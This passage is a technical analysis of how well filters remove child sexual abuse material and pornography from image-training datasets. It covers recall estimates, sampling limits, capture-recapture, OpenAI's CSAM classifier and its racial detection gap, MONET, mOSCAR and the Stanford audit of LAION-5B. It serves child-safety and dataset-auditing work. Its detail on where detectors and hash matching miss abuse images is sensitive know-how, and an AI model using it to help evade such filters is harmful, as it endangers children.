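| Child images left | about 9,800 | 518,776 |
| Child images as a share of what is left | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The same filter missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face as in CC3M. CC3M's tidier captions may explain part of this. The team checked whether LLaVA had an advantage on CC3M because its training data included some of the same images, but leaving those images out changed recall by no more than three percentage points. A developer who had measured recall on CC3M and assumed that it held for LAION-Face would have expected about 250,000 child images to remain, less than half the estimated number.

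The figure of 518,776 is imprecise because it depends on a recall measured on only 237 child images. Sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from about 350,000 to 690,000. The CC3M figure is a minimum because the calculation covers only the estimated 41.9% of images that contain people.

The filter also removed many images that did not show a child, about 5.6 million of the roughly 9.2 million it took out of LAION-Face. A developer might accept this loss when the goal is to keep children out of a model, but the loss isn't random, because a word list removes whole topics whose captions happen to contain a matching string of letters.

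Nearly all of these child images are presumably ordinary photographs, harmless in themselves, but a generator may be able to combine them with sexual images. Creţu and colleagues could not test that combination for legal and ethical reasons, so they trained models on the filtered data and tested a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses.

### Putting the two detectors together

These results give a rough idea of how the proxy for CSAM would perform. Suppose the nudity detector finds 96% of abuse images, about what LAION measured for its first classifier on adult pornography, and Rekognition finds 86% of the children. The proxy flags an image only if both detectors succeed, so if their misses are independent, its recall is 0.96 × 0.86, or about 83%. Its real recall could be much lower, because both figures come from lawful pictures and an abuse image may hide the face that an age estimator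 needs.

False positives would be a bigger problem for anyone reporting what the proxy finds. LAION's detector tagged about 175 million pairs as NSFW. If nearly all of them show adults and Rekognition misclassifies 7.1% of those adults as children, the proxy would wrongly flag about 12 million images. Deleting those images would not harm a training set, but reporting them would overwhelm a hotline, as Amazon's much smaller batch of false reports showed.

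#### Abuse images in NudeNet

The proxy's main attraction is that its makers need only lawful images, but they may end up with unlawful ones anyway. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the charity had found such images in NudeNet, a dataset researchers use to build nudity detectors. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, NudeNet holds more than 700,000 images scraped from the internet, and more than 120 of them show identified or known victims. A newspaper story reposted as Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025) instead refers to images of more than 120 victims in Canada and the United States, so the number of images could be larger.

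Both figures are minimums, since they cover only victims somebody had already recognised. Even so, 120 in 700,000 is about 170 per million, whereas Amazon confirmed at most two per million in its training data. The two organisations searched in different ways, so the ratio is only indicative, but I would expect a large difference because people who scrape the web for nudity collect from the sites where abuse images are most likely to be. A nudity dataset therefore needs a hash scan even more than a general crawl does.

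More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet by then. Maiberg (2025) reports in 404 Media that the Centre looked at 50 academic projects and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the finished classifier. Only the first group would have needed copies of the images on their own computers, because the classifier runs without its training data. The host removed the dataset after the Centre's warning, according to the AI Incident Database's *NudeNet* entry.

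### Classifiers trained on real abuse images

A classifier trained on confirmed CSAM can learn what abuse images look like without relying on a visible face or on nudity. Because the law limits access to such images, only a few organisations can build one. OpenAI lists two in its guide for developers. Thorn sells one as part of its product Safer, and Google's Content Safety API prioritises the images most likely to be CSAM for human review.

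On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a third classifier with a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it works. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. Companies had relied on such classifiers for years without published error rates.

OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on material from past NCMEC cases, under controlled access, so it could measure recall directly. It offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. The classifier returns a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated, which matters to a hotline trying to work out whether there is a real child to rescue.

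#### Results on uploaded images

OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate that the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising precision from 10% to 19%.

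This helps reviewers, who have to look at half as many images to find the same amount of abuse. But the comparison doesn't show that the new classifier finds more abuse. It also doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed, which determines how many remain after filtering.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as novel CSAM, which is precision at a strict cut-off. The video-making service invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one category.

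Precision on a web crawl would probably be far lower than 72%, because abuse images are likely to be much rarer on ordinary web pages than people who set out to make them are among a generator's users. ROOST notes a warning in the card that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

#### Who the classifier misses

The most worrying result in the card is the racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people and 84.5% to 90.3% of those tagged with other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black people, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for other groups (9.7% to 15.5%).

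A filter like this changes both how many abuse images remain and who appears in them. Suppose 10% of the abuse images in a crawl show Black children, and the filter's recall is 61.3% on those images and 87% on the rest. Black children would then appear in about 25% of the abuse images that remain.

The cause is still unclear. Rodriguez and colleagues mention that OpenAI depends on data from other organisations, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of what people look like. They expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers, but those companies publish nothing comparable, so nobody can check. A classifier trained on Britain's police database might do better or worse. ROOST adds that the card reports weaker results for the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video.

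Both commentaries praise OpenAI's decision to publish, but they are not independent of each other. Camille François, who co-wrote the first, works at ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into Coop, ROOST's free review tool. The praise for openness still seems deserved, because nobody can give comparable miss rates for competing classifiers. Outsiders now know that this one misses at least one abuse image in ten for nearly every racial group tested, and more than one in three for one group.

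#### Real training data or a proxy

No published test seems to have run a CSAM classifier and the nudity-plus-age proxy on the same abuse images. OpenAI measured recall of 61% to 90%, depending on the group, on real abuse images. The 83% worked out above for the proxy falls within that range, but it comes from multiplying two results on lawful pictures and assuming that they carry over to abuse images. A developer who can get access to a classifier trained on CSAM has good reason to prefer it.

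According to ROOST, an organisation that wants OpenAI's classifier must be able to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC. A university group cleaning a dataset may lack the staff that a social network already has for this, and may use the proxy or ordinary NSFW filters instead for that reason alone.

ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests in its card. Until those exist, each company's figures will come from its own test set, with its own mix of easy and difficult images.

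### Several detectors at once: MONET

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes how a well-resourced team now filters an open dataset. The dataset, from the company Jasper, has 103.8 million image-text pairs, which the team selected from 2.9 billion. Most of the original pairs came from LAION and COYO, a similar collection. The team first dropped small or unattractive pictures from these two sources, then added smaller collections and AI-generated images and removed some duplicates. This left 121.1 million images to check for safety.

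The safety check had three steps:

1. For images from LAION, keep only those that also appear in the safe version of LAION's repaired dataset. This removed 1.29 million.
2. Run three NSFW detectors on everything and delete an image if any of them flags it. This removed another 1.19 million.
3. Take a small set of NSFW images and inspect the 100 most similar images in the dataset for each. The team found nothing harmful.

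Together, the first two steps removed 2.1% of the images and left 118.6 million. Later steps, such as removing watermarked images and more duplicates, reduced the set to its final 103.8 million.

Two of the detectors, Jasper's own and one from the dating-app company Bumble, return a continuous score. Jasper's team set the cut-off for its own detector by hand and used Bumble's recommended value for the other. The third, Falcon, gives only a yes-or-no result. Many of the images the team checked just above the cut-off for Bumble's detector were harmless sculptures and paintings of nudes. Falcon also rejected many pictures that were mild or not clearly unsafe. The filtering therefore removed some art and ordinary photographs from MONET, which Aubin and colleagues accepted in order to miss fewer unsafe images.

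Deleting every image that any detector flags makes sense when false positives do little harm, and its recall is never lower than the best single detector's. The gain in recall depends on whether the detectors miss the same images. Aubin and colleagues expected their detectors to fail in different ways, but they didn't measure recall for any of them or for the combination. In Creţu and colleagues' test, an image-based detector and a caption-based one still missed many of the same images. Three image-based detectors could easily have more misses in common.

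According to MONET's documentation, the first filtering step removes known CSAM, but that step applies only to images from LAION. About 44 million real images in the final dataset came from other sources, including 18.5 million from COYO, which draws on the same web archive as LAION. The paper describes no hash scan for these images, so any abuse images among them would have been removed only if one of the three NSFW detectors flagged them. Unlike Creţu and colleagues, Jasper did not try to remove images of children.

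The nearest-neighbour check is weaker evidence than it sounds. It uses embeddings from DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, and counts two images as similar if their embeddings are close. Inspecting an NSFW image's closest neighbours is a quick way to find a cluster that all three detectors missed. But 20 starting images, for instance, would lead to at most 2,000 others out of 118.6 million. Those are also the images most like typical pornography, which the detectors were already best at catching, so an unusual image that got past all three is unlikely to be among them. Inspecting 2,000 random images would have been less likely to reveal a hidden cluster, but it would have let the team put an upper limit on the share of harmful images left.

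MONET makes it easier for others to check for harmful images. Jasper distributes the images themselves instead of links, so an auditor can examine exactly what a developer trained on. It also publishes every image's Bumble score, which lets users apply a stricter cut-off, and a search index for finding similar images. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that their filters don't have perfect recall, and they advise anyone who deploys a model trained on MONET to also run a safety classifier on its output.

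## Calculating how much a filter leaves behind

The number of harmful images that survive filtering depends on the size of the dataset, the base rate and the filter's recall. For *N* images, a base rate *b* and a recall *r*,

harmful images left = *N* × *b* × (1 − *r*).

The false positive rate *f* has no effect on that number, but it determines how many harmless images the developer loses, and therefore the filter's precision:

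precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The table applies an example filter, with 94% recall and a 1% false positive rate, to a dataset of 2 billion images at two base rates, one in a million and 3%. The first is in the range of what Amazon found for listed abuse images, and the second is the share of LAION-5B that LAION tagged as NSFW.

| | Base rate of one in a million | Base rate of 3% |
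|---|---|---|
| Harmful images before filtering | 2,000 | 60 million |
| Harmful images removed | 1,880 | 56.4 million |
| Harmful images left | 120 | 3.6 million |
| Harmless images removed | about 20 million | 19.4 million |
| Precision | about 0.01% | about 74% |
| Harmful share of what is left | 1 in 16.5 million | about 1 in 530 |

The filter misses 6% of the harmful images in both columns, although its precision is very low in the first and much higher in the second. Precision and the number of images removed are almost no help in estimating how much harmful material is left. In the first column, the filter deletes 20 million images, but fewer than 2,000 of them are harmful.

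A developer who doesn't know the base rate can work from the harmful images the filter found:

harmful images left = confirmed finds × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

In the first column this gives 1,880 × 0.06 / 0.94 = 120. Amazon confirmed 4,376 abuse images in its training data. If its scan had the 57% recall of the earlier hash-list example, about 3,300 would remain, compared with about 490 at 90% recall. Nobody outside Amazon can tell which estimate is closer, and Amazon may not know either.

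Some developers and regulators prefer accuracy, the share of all images that the filter classifies correctly. If one image in a million is harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9999% accurate. The European Union's Digital Services Act nevertheless asks social networks for "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" here should be read as precision and recall. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones.

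### Why a clean sample proves little

The obvious way to check a filtered dataset is to inspect a random sample of the remaining images. If a share *p* of them is harmful, the chance that *n* random images include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 images, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Finding nothing harmful in 1,000 random images therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of the dataset is harmful, which is up to about 6 million images in a dataset of 2 billion.

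Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: after *n* clean images, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Random images inspected, none harmful | Upper limit on the harmful share | Upper limit in 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 600,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 60,000 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 2,000 |

One person working full-time would need about two years to inspect 3 million images at five seconds each. This would still show only that the dataset has at most 2,000 harmful images, the same number that the first column's dataset had before filtering.

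A small check could miss even the much larger remainder in the other column, 3.6 million pornographic images. With 1 harmful image in 530, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two on average, but about 15% of such samples would contain none, and a developer who drew one of those could truthfully report a clean sample.

The rule of three also requires a random sample, so it can't be applied to MONET's nearest-neighbour check.

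Estimating a rate takes far more images than putting a limit on it. Wei and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen items a person has to label to get within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence. The number is 865 when one item in ten is harmful, 9,508 when it is one in a hundred, and 95,941 when it is one in a thousand. Each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many labels, so a rate of one in a million would require about 96 million.

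### What mOSCAR's check can establish

Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) describe *mOSCAR*, a dataset of 303 million web documents in 163 languages, with 1.15 billion images. Like LAION, they started from Common Crawl, but they kept whole pages of text and images instead of single captions.

The team first dropped documents whose text matched a list of adult terms. It then ran nsfw-detector on the images. If this gave pornography and sexualised drawings a combined probability above 0.8, the team ran NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. An image counted as NSFW only if NudeNet then found an exposed body part with a probability above 0.5. The team removed every document that contained such an image, which took out 0.5% of the images.

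Requiring two detectors to agree before deleting an image reduces false positives but lowers recall, because an image that either detector misses stays in the dataset. If each detector catches 90% of NSFW images and their misses are independent, both will flag 81% of them. Futeral and colleagues required agreement because they found that nsfw-detector was gender-biased and that NudeNet often flagged pictures with no people in them. MONET's team instead deleted any image that at least one detector flagged.

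The team inspected 1,000 of the removed images and judged 63.4% of them NSFW. It also inspected 1,000 of the images it had kept and found none. This looks like a filter that misses almost nothing, but the recall could be much lower:

- NSFW images removed: 0.5% × 63.4% = 0.317% of all images.
- NSFW images kept, at most: 99.5% × 0.3% = 0.299% of all images.
- Recall, at least: 0.317 / (0.317 + 0.299) = about 51%.

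The clean sample therefore rules out a recall much below one half, but little else. The next table shows how often a check of 1,000 kept images would find no harmful ones, for several values of the true recall.

| True recall | NSFW share of the kept images | Chance of finding none in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 97% |
| 94% | 0.02% | 82% |
| 75% | 0.11% | 35% |
| 51% | 0.30% | 5% |

If the true recall were 75%, a check of this size would find no missed images about one time in three. Showing that recall was at least 94% would have required checking about 15,000 images and finding none that the filter had missed. At five seconds per image, that would take about 20 hours, so a convincing check is practical for ordinary pornography.

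*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that when a sample of the kept items contains no hits, the usual estimate of recall is exactly 100%. It also gives an example where the estimates are much too high on average. The effect would be smaller for mOSCAR. If the true recall were 75%, many repeated checks of 1,000 images would give an average estimate of about 79%, because a third of the checks would find no hits and so give an estimate of 100%.

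The team removed whole documents, which complicates the calculation. Removing a pornographic image also removed any holiday photograph on the same page, so the precision of the two detectors was probably higher than 63.4%. An NSFW picture that both detectors missed was also removed if they flagged another picture on its page. The 51% is therefore a lower limit for the share of NSFW images that the whole procedure removed, and the detectors' own recall on single images could be below 51%. Pictures from one page also tend to resemble each other. If the 1,000 kept images came from a few hundred pages, they carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, and the limit is weaker.

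#### The abuse classifier

The team searched for CSAM separately, with Thorn's classifier, and removed every document with an image that scored above 0.4, a cut-off chosen to favour recall over precision. This removed 0.07% of the images, or 700 per million, whereas Amazon confirmed at most two per million. Amazon's figure leaves out unlisted images, and mOSCAR's includes harmless pictures from the same pages, but a 350-fold difference suggests that most of what the classifier removed was harmless, which would be normal when CSAM is so rare. The 0.07% therefore doesn't show how much CSAM the crawl contained or how much is still there.

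### Sampling by classifier score

Random samples of a filtered dataset waste effort, because nearly every image in them is obviously harmless. A more efficient check, stratified sampling, uses a classifier to decide where people should look:

1. Score every kept image with a classifier.
2. Sort the images by score and divide them into bands.
3. Draw a random sample from each band and have people label it.
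4. Multiply the harmful share found in each band by the number of images in the band, and add up the results.

Here is an invented example with 1 million kept images, of which people label 1,500.

| Band | Images | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated harmful images in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 500 | 2 | 360 |
| Lowest-scoring 90% | 900,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

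The estimate is 1,360 harmful images, or 0.14% of the million. A simple random sample of 1,500 would probably have included about two of them, too few for a useful estimate.

Wei and colleagues explain that a poor classifier doesn't bias this estimate, because people make the final decision and every image has a known chance of being drawn. A poor classifier only makes the check less efficient. Labelling the images with another classifier would bias the estimate, since that classifier's mistakes would carry over into the result.

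The saving in labels depends on how well the classifier separates the two kinds of item. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) gives a favourable example from text, where a classifier picks out paragraphs about wages. Most of these paragraphs scored above 0.9 and few scored below 0.6. With 60 labelled paragraphs from each of ten score bands, the recall estimates had a spread of 0.014 around a true value of 0.95, against 0.034 for random sampling. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version of the method saved up to half the labels and the worst saved none.

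The estimate is least certain for the lowest band. In the example above, finding no harmful images in a sample of 500 still allows a harmful share of up to 0.6%, or 5,400 of the band's 900,000 images, which is four times the estimate for the whole dataset. If the classifier has a blind spot, this band could hold most of the remaining harmful images, and a filter is most likely to have missed those images.

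Wei and colleagues recommend a pilot round to estimate how mixed each band is, then assigning labels to each band in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each band so that a band with no hits still gets labels. In the example, this rule assigns about 80% of the labels to the lowest band. Reviewers would again spend most of their time on harmless pictures, which is why the savings are modest.

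### Published estimates of recall

The best-documented estimates from real traffic come from Reddit, not from image datasets. Wei and colleagues measured what share of personal attacks moderators removed from six Reddit forums in December 2022. For each forum, they collected up to 100,000 comments, sorted the visible ones into eight equal bands by a classifier's score, and labelled 50 from each band. They had no complete record of removed comments, so they assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack, which makes each recall figure an upper limit.

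| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.77% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.89% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.06% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.65% | 84% |

The figure for r/legaladvice is the least reliable. Its moderators delete many comments for being off topic, and counting those as attacks inflates the result. The figure also depends on only six attacks found among 400 labelled comments. Finding three attacks would have given a recall of about 91%, and finding ten would have given about 75%, so the published margin of about ±2 percentage points is too narrow.

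The design would work for pornography in an image dataset, where the base rate is similar, but not for CSAM. Even the lowest rate in the table is 15,000 times higher than one in a million, and reviewers would need legal permission to view what they found. No published study seems to have measured recall directly on a crawl where harmful images were that rare. OpenAI avoided the rarity problem by testing its classifier on confirmed CSAM, but the result applies to a web crawl only if the abuse images there are about as hard to recognise.

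### Planting test images

A developer can use the same idea without access to illegal material by planting lawful images of known content in the dataset before filtering. If the developer plants 1,000 lawful pornographic pictures and the filter removes 940, its estimated recall on such pictures is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 95%. The interval depends only on the planted images, so it is equally narrow whether the crawl contains 60 million harmful images or 2,000.

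The planted images need realistic captions and have to go through every step that real ones do, including resizing and any caption filter. The developer should keep a list of them so that it can remove any that get through. It also needs to use images that weren't in the detector's training data, or the test will measure how well the detector memorized that data.

Planting can also test a hash scan. The developer adds the hashes of some lawful photographs to its own copy of the list, plants recompressed and resized copies of them, and counts the matches. This measures only how well the software matches listed images.

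The main weakness of testing a filter with planted images is that people choose which images to plant. They tend to pick clear examples, which any detector finds more easily than small, dark or partly covered ones. A 94% recall on planted images is therefore best treated as an upper limit on recall for the real ones.

### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed images from the overlap between two searches, without planted images or prior knowledge of the base rate. Biologists developed it to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

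Suppose detector A finds 900 harmful images and detector B finds 800, and 720 of them are the same. B's finds serve as a test set for A: A caught 720 of those 800, or 90%. If A is equally good at finding the rest, its 900 finds are 90% of the total, so the total is 1,000. In general, if A finds *N*<sub>A</sub> images, B finds *N*<sub>B</sub> and both find *N*<sub>AB</sub>,

total ≈ *N*<sub>A</sub> × *N*<sub>B</sub> / *N*<sub>AB</sub>, and

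missed by both ≈ (*N*<sub>A</sub> − *N*<sub>AB</sub>) × (*N*<sub>B</sub> − *N*<sub>AB</sub>) / *N*<sub>AB</sub>.

Here the detectors found 980 different images between them, and the second formula gives 180 × 80 / 720 = 20 missed by both.

Webster and Kemp derive a slightly larger estimate, which adds 1 to each bracket, and a formula for its standard deviation. In this example, the estimate is 20.4 and the standard deviation is about 5. The method becomes very imprecise when the overlap is small. One of their examples comes from a study that compared two lists of men, with 323 and 101 entries but only 3 in common. The estimated total was about 11,000, with a standard deviation of 7,600.

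The counts must include only images that are actually harmful. False positives from different detectors rarely coincide, so including them would make the overlap look too small and the estimated total too large. If 3% of the images are harmful, people can estimate the true counts by checking a random sample of those flagged by A alone, by B alone and by both. If only one in a million is harmful, each detector might flag 20 million harmless images for every 2,000 harmful ones, and confirming which are harmful becomes most of the work.

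### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that detectors A and B find images independently. This is often untrue, because images that are hard for one detector to find tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that the dataset in the example also contains 250 harmful images that neither detector can recognise, perhaps because both use CLIP embeddings, which barely capture the relevant detail. The counts are still 900, 800 and 720, and the estimate is still 1,000. But the true total is 1,250, so the two detectors have missed 270 images instead of 20, and A's recall is 72% instead of 90%. This error can't be detected from the three counts. Webster and Kemp warn that when a group of items is much harder to find, both searchers will overrate their search, and they recommend treating the estimate as a lower limit in such cases.

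Creţu and colleagues' hand-labelled pictures from LAION-Face can be used to test capture-recapture. Of the 237 that showed a child, Rekognition found about 204 and DeepSeek-V3 about 160. Both found about 145, so Rekognition alone found about 59 and DeepSeek-V3 alone about 15. The capture-recapture estimate of the number missed by both is therefore 59 × 15 / 145, or about 6. The actual number was 18, three times as many.

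Misses can also cluster by who is in the picture, as in the racial gap that Rodriguez and colleagues describe in OpenAI's classifier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 abuse images show Black children, and two detectors each catch 61% of those and 87% of the rest. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, both detectors miss 30 images, while capture-recapture estimates 22. Half of those 30 show Black children, compared with a tenth of the 1,000.

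#### How much two filters leave

How much a second filter helps also depends on whether the two filters miss the same images. If each filter misses 10% of harmful images, the misses are independent, and the developer deletes everything either filter flags, 10% × 10% = 1% of the harmful images remain. If both filters miss exactly the same images, the second adds nothing and 10% remain. Of the 60 million harmful images in the 3% example, 600,000 would remain in the first case and 6 million in the second.

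The cases in between follow from the correlation *ρ* between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical. For miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>,

share missed by both = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) × *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)).

Two filters that each catch 90% of harmful material would together miss 1% + 9% × *ρ* of it, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. In Creţu and colleagues' test, the correlation between Rekognition's misses and DeepSeek's was about 0.19. At that correlation, the two 90% filters would leave 2.7%, nearly three times the 1% given by multiplying their miss rates. Less than 1% could remain only if each filter were especially good at catching what the other misses.

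#### Finding out whether misses overlap

It is impossible to tell from two detectors alone whether their misses are correlated. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count patients or drug users from overlapping lists, and *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that testing for independence requires at least three sources. The French review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a typical case in which the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis often also report it to a disease register, so a patient on one list is likely to be on the other, and the estimated number of cases is too low. The review strongly recommends using three sources, but found only one study that did.

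A third detector helps because the images it finds can be used to test whether the other two are independent. Suppose detector C finds 500 harmful images, of which A also found 450 and B found 400. If A and B were independent, they would share about 360 of the 500. If they share 385, they tend to find and miss the same images. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* corrected for such links with log-linear models, which add a term for each pair of sources that may depend on each other. With three sources, the analyst has to choose among eight possible models. No model can correct for images that none of the three detectors can detect.

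Companies could publish the overlap between their filters themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, on the safety of an image generator, defines measures for the share of forbidden images caught by a check on the finished image, by a check on the user's request, by the request check alone, and by either check. Readers can use these to calculate how far the two checks overlap. For example, if the image check catches 90% and the request check 80%, independent checks would leave 8% for the request check to catch alone. If it caught only 3% alone, the two checks would mostly be catching the same images. The measures depend on an automated grader that decides which images are forbidden by consensus of ten judgements. An image that the grader wrongly accepts counts as harmless, and repeated judgements by the same grader are unlikely to correct a systematic error.

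For CSAM, the most useful pair would probably be a classifier trained on real abuse images and the nudity-plus-age proxy, because they fail in different ways. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, a company choosing between products typically can't find out which approach a vendor uses. So it may pay for a second detector without knowing whether the share of abuse images left behind will fall to 1% or stay near 10%.

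## Searching LAION-5B for child abuse images, and repairing it

LAION tried to remove child abuse images before it released any data, but it used only CLIP and word lists, without a hash list. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, describes the filter as it ran on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. LAION (2023) later pointed to the same description when asked how it had kept CSAM out of LAION-5B. The filter had four main steps:

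1. Compare each image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of a list of category names, some harmless ("selfie", "landscape") and some pornographic.
2. Tag the image "NSFW" if its two closest categories are both pornographic, "UNSURE" if one of them is, and "UNLIKELY" if neither is.
3. Among images tagged NSFW or UNSURE, drop those whose captions contain a word related to children or teenagers.
4. Compare the remaining tagged images with a second list of categories, and drop those whose closest or second-closest category relates to children.

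This is an early form of the nudity-plus-age proxy, and it removed an image only if the nudity and age checks both worked. LAION's members labelled 3,456 images from the finished dataset by hand, which gives some idea of how well the nudity check did. Twelve of the images were NSFW, and the NSFW tag had caught four of them, a recall of 33%. With so few examples, the true recall could be anywhere from about 14% to 61%. The tag also wrongly flagged 73 harmless images.

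Schuhmann concluded that the poor tagging didn't matter because pornography made up less than 1% of the data. That is defensible for legal pornography in a research dataset, but poor tagging matters a great deal for abuse images, because the age tests ran only on images that step 2 had flagged. If step 2 also missed two thirds of the abuse images, the whole filter removed at most a third of them. It may have done somewhat better, because images tagged UNSURE also went on to the age tests, and the published figures don't show how many of the eight missed images had that tag.

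The many harmless pictures among the dropped images show only that the filter's precision was low, though Schuhmann took them as a sign that it was strict.

Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel criticised the word lists for including words that made little sense to him, such as a legal term for age that people who post abuse images don't use and that CLIP hardly connects with any visual features. He said that with help from a child-safety organisation, LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the data. That is too optimistic, because hash matching often misses altered copies. But LAION had the images on its own machines then, so it could have run a far more complete scan than any outsider could later.

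### The Stanford audit

People suspected long before the audit that the filter had missed something. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 chat message in which LAION's lead engineer wrote that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 somebody reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote in 2023 that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in the data and found none. Few people could lawfully look for it, so the evidence on both sides was anecdotal.

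The audit began with a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had come across a caption that seemed to describe abuse. Thiel's team ran the first suspicious sample through PhotoDNA and got no matches. In September 2023, the team began looking for a systematic method. Thiel (2023) published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

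#### Choosing what to scan

The PhotoDNA service accepts five images a second by default, and at that rate checking all of LAION-5B would take 37 years. So Thiel started with the entries that LAION's own detector had scored as most likely to be NSFW. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team went through more than 32 million entries, about one in 180 of those in the dataset. Thiel mentioned using PhotoDNA on hundreds of thousands of images, so the team probably examined most of the 32 million in some other way, perhaps by their scores alone.

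#### Matching without looking

The Stanford researchers sent only web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each picture, hashed it and reported whether it matched a known abuse image. This meant Stanford never stored or viewed the pictures. The team passed the matching addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts are legally allowed to view abuse images. The analysts identified false positives, recorded the type of abuse, and marked the images in which they could not tell the person's age.

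Their work also let the team take the CLIP embedding of each confirmed image and search the dataset for its nearest neighbours. A false positive would have spoiled this search. In Thiel's example, a wrongly flagged photograph of a toaster would have led only to more toasters.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one segment of the non-English data. PhotoDNA first matched 27 entries to known abuse images. A search for their nearest neighbours found 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. That is about one in 22, a far higher rate than in the dataset as a whole. The 88 entries contained only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

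To find abuse images that were not on any list, the team used a temporary cloud environment to run Thorn's classifier on images that PhotoDNA had not matched. The team sent the addresses of the highest-scoring images to the Canadian Centre.

Finally, NCMEC gave the team access to exact hashes of known CSAM, and the team compared them with the hashes in the dataset's metadata. Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it", since it misses altered copies, but at this scale it still found a number of images.

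| Method | What it could find | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Listed images and lightly altered copies | Unlisted images, dead links, and entries nobody submitted |
| Nearest neighbours, then PhotoDNA | Listed images that the first selection had passed over | Unlisted images and dead links |
| Thorn's classifier | Unlisted images | Images that scored too low, and dead links |
| Exact hashes | Exact copies of listed images, even at dead links | Unlisted images and every altered copy |

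The four methods work better together than any one does alone, but all four could miss an unlisted image whose link had died. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible", so no person ever confirmed or ruled out some of the suspected images.

### What the audit counted

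404 Media reported that the team found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM and that outside experts validated 1,008 of them. David (2023), in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, instead reported "at least 1,679" illegal images on the day of publication, and some accounts give 1,673.

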